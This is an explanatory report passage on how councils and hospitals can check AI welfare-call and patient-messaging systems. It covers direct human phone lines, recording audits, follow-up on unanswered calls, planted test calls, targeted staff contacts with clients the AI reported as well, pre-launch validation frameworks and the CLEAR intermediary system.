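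The AI calls may not last either. At the Seoul symposium, participants described people abandoning services when a government pilot ended and they had to pay. A client whose visits were replaced by AI calls could then lose the calls too. A council can guard against the loss of visits by writing a minimum number of human contacts into the contract and publishing how many took place, alongside the number of automated calls.

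### A human on request

The cheapest safeguard is a telephone number that reaches a person without going through the AI. It catches any problem that a client notices and is willing to mention, but it doesn't help a client who thinks the office already knows about the problem or who has forgotten the number exists.

In Pyeongchang, participants could say "Help me" to the speaker and reach a control centre staffed day and night. The system made this connection three times in six months, each time because the speaker had misheard something else. No participant had a real emergency, so the study can't show whether the function would have worked in one.

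Offering a call seems to work much better than waiting for a request. When PALOMA offered people in Madrid follow-up, 34% accepted. If the agency's AI made the same offer to each client every three months and the same share accepted, staff would have about 26 extra calls a week, which would take a little over four hours at ten minutes each. But the request would still go through the AI, and staff who receive it may not reach the client. Madrid's staff failed to reach 147 of the 625 people they tried to call back. The client therefore also needs the direct number, preferably on a card by the phone.

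### The original recording

Staff with access to the recording can recover what a summary left out, provided that someone has a reason to listen. Random listening finds such omissions slowly. In the agency whose software omits 4% of warning signs, about 0.8 signs go missing each week among 1,000 calls. A supervisor who spends two and a half hours each week playing 50 randomly chosen calls will find one about every 25 weeks.

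She will find more if she chooses calls from people who have just left hospital or whose answers have become shorter. A second AI model could compare every transcript with its summary and send her any differences. This would cost very little and should catch many omissions, though not words that the speech recognition missed. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, one American doctor asked for spot checks of AI interpreting too, and for a fallback plan if it didn't seem to be working.

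### Silence as a reason to check

If staff must follow up unanswered calls, they can discover a fall, a hospital admission or a broken phone. At the Seoul symposium, a NAVER manager said that 90% of CareCall's calls connect, rising to 96% after its operations centre follows up. At those rates, the agency would have 100 unanswered calls a week, and 40 clients would still be unreachable after a follow-up. Visiting all 40 could take a full working week. A neighbour or relative could explain many of the missed calls in a few minutes, so the office should ask each client for such a contact at the start.

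The office also has to decide how long to wait before checking on someone who has stopped responding. In Pyeongchang, the system flagged anyone who had not responded for three days, unless the participant preferred a different limit, and staff dealt with the flags on working days. If a woman answered on a Wednesday and fell soon afterwards, the flag would appear on Saturday and staff would not see it until Monday. A limit of one day would bring help sooner, but staff would also have to check on many people who were only away visiting family.

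This safeguard misses everyone who answers and says that she is fine.

### Planted test cases

An agency can also have actors take the AI's calls under invented names, mention known warning signs and see what reaches the social worker. This tests the whole channel, including whether anyone opens the alert. It is also efficient, because every test call contains something to find. If the software drops 4% of warning signs, 75 planted calls have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure:

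1 − 0.96^75 ≈ 0.95

At three minutes a call, that takes less than four hours. The agency should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. A supervisor who knows which clients are invented has to stop staff before they send an ambulance to one.

The weakness of testing with actors is that, unlike many real clients, they speak clearly, hear the question and know which symptom they are supposed to mention. Simulated clients have a similar problem. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* describes a test in which one AI model plays a person at risk of suicide while another responds. The automated scores agreed well with clinicians' judgments, but the realism of the simulated people was mixed. An agency could make its tests harder by basing the scripts on recordings of calls that went wrong, including the hesitations and background noise from the television.

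### Ringing people who seem well

The most direct check is for a member of staff to contact clients whom the AI reported to be well. She should talk to them before reading the AI's summary, so that it doesn't influence her questions, and visit some of them instead of phoning.

In the agency's usual week, the AI flags 67 clients and leaves 933 unflagged, two of whom are in trouble. If staff contact n unflagged clients at random and always recognise trouble when they meet it, the chance of finding at least one missed client is

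1 − (1 − 2/933)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 1,400. That is more than the number of unflagged clients, so the agency would have to spread the contacts over many weeks, with different people in trouble each time. At 50 ten-minute contacts a week, this would take about eight hours a week for 28 weeks. If staff recognised only half of the people in trouble, as the volunteer does, it would take about a year.

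Random contacts reveal a bad channel much sooner. If the AI's sensitivity were 50%, ten of 941 unflagged clients would be in trouble, and about 280 random contacts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 50 contacts a week, that would take less than six weeks. Random contacts are therefore a reasonable way to detect a bad system, though they will rescue few of the people a good one misses.

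To find more of the missed clients, the agency should contact high-risk people more often. For example, it might identify 200 unflagged clients who have a serious illness, have recently left hospital or have fallen before. If on average 1.5 of the two missed clients are in this group, the agency could give the group 40 of its 50 weekly contacts and choose the other ten from the remaining 733 clients.

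| | 50 at random | 40 high-risk, 10 others |
|---|---|---|
| Missed clients found in a year | About 6 | About 16 |
| Time for a 95% chance of finding one | 28 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Average time between contacts, high-risk client | 19 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Average time between contacts, other client | 19 weeks | 73 weeks |

The second plan finds almost three times as many people for the same eight hours. But clients outside the high-risk group would go well over a year, on average, without hearing from a person. The agency can't stop contacting them altogether, because the list of high-risk clients may be wrong in the same way as the AI. It should also draw up the list from hospital discharges and medical histories, not from the AI's own scores. To estimate the total number of misses, it has to work out the share of people in trouble in each group and multiply it by the size of that group.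 Otherwise the high-risk clients would inflate the estimate.

### Testing the channel from end to end

These checks find failures in a service that is already running. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* calls for simulations beforehand as well as monitoring afterwards, and points out that clinical testing of such systems has been limited. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a way to organise the testing before launch. An evaluator would examine six areas:

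- whether the system recognises speech that matters clinically;
- whether it preserves what the patient meant;
- whether its content fits local medical practice;
- whether it recognises danger and can pass the case to a human who is actually available;
- whether the patient understands what she hears and is able to act on it;
- who governs the system across all these stages.

The evaluator would first define what the system is for, and clinicians would decide which failures are critical. Hussein sets no universal pass marks but makes some requirements "non-compensatory", meaning that a good result elsewhere can't make up for failing one. In an invented example, a system that follows up Somali-speaking patients after surgery does well on average but misses a warning sign, which alone could stop its launch.

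Hussein calls the framework an untested proposal. It is also strict, and if the Somali patients have no other follow-up, blocking the system leaves them with none. A hospital could instead judge each task separately, which fits Hussein's emphasis on the task and its risk. It could let the system remind patients about appointments and tell them how to reach a nurse, but keep it away from questions about fever or bleeding until it passes. This works only if the patients understand that a reminder call is not a medical check.

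### CLEAR, an AI between patient and clinician

An AI system can instead be designed so that patient and clinician still talk to each other. *In the Middle, Not on Top* (Gong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR, a messaging system for places where a doctor may see 40 to 80 patients a day for five to seven minutes each. After an appointment, the patient can ask CLEAR to explain the instructions in simpler words and help her write the questions she was too embarrassed to ask. The clinician gets a short summary of what the patient is unsure about and replies personally. CLEAR does not make medical decisions or speak for either of them.

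Gong and colleagues developed CLEAR with six clinicians and 20 patients, then tried it with eight clinicians and 20 patients. Patients reported more confidence in understanding and discussing their care, and clinicians said they had less to prepare. The studies were small and did not establish whether anyone's health improved. CLEAR also depends on the patient having a clinician to see, which someone without any regular contact lacks.

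CLEAR is still an intermediary, and its summary can omit things. Gong and colleagues warn of "narrative stabilization", in which people come to treat a summary as the authoritative record even though it leaves out nuance or doubt. The patient is better placed to prevent this than someone who receives an automated welfare call, because she helps write the question and can see whether the answer fits it. If she asks why her shoes have become tight and the doctor replies about her diet, she can ask again at her next appointment, where the doctor can also examine her feet.
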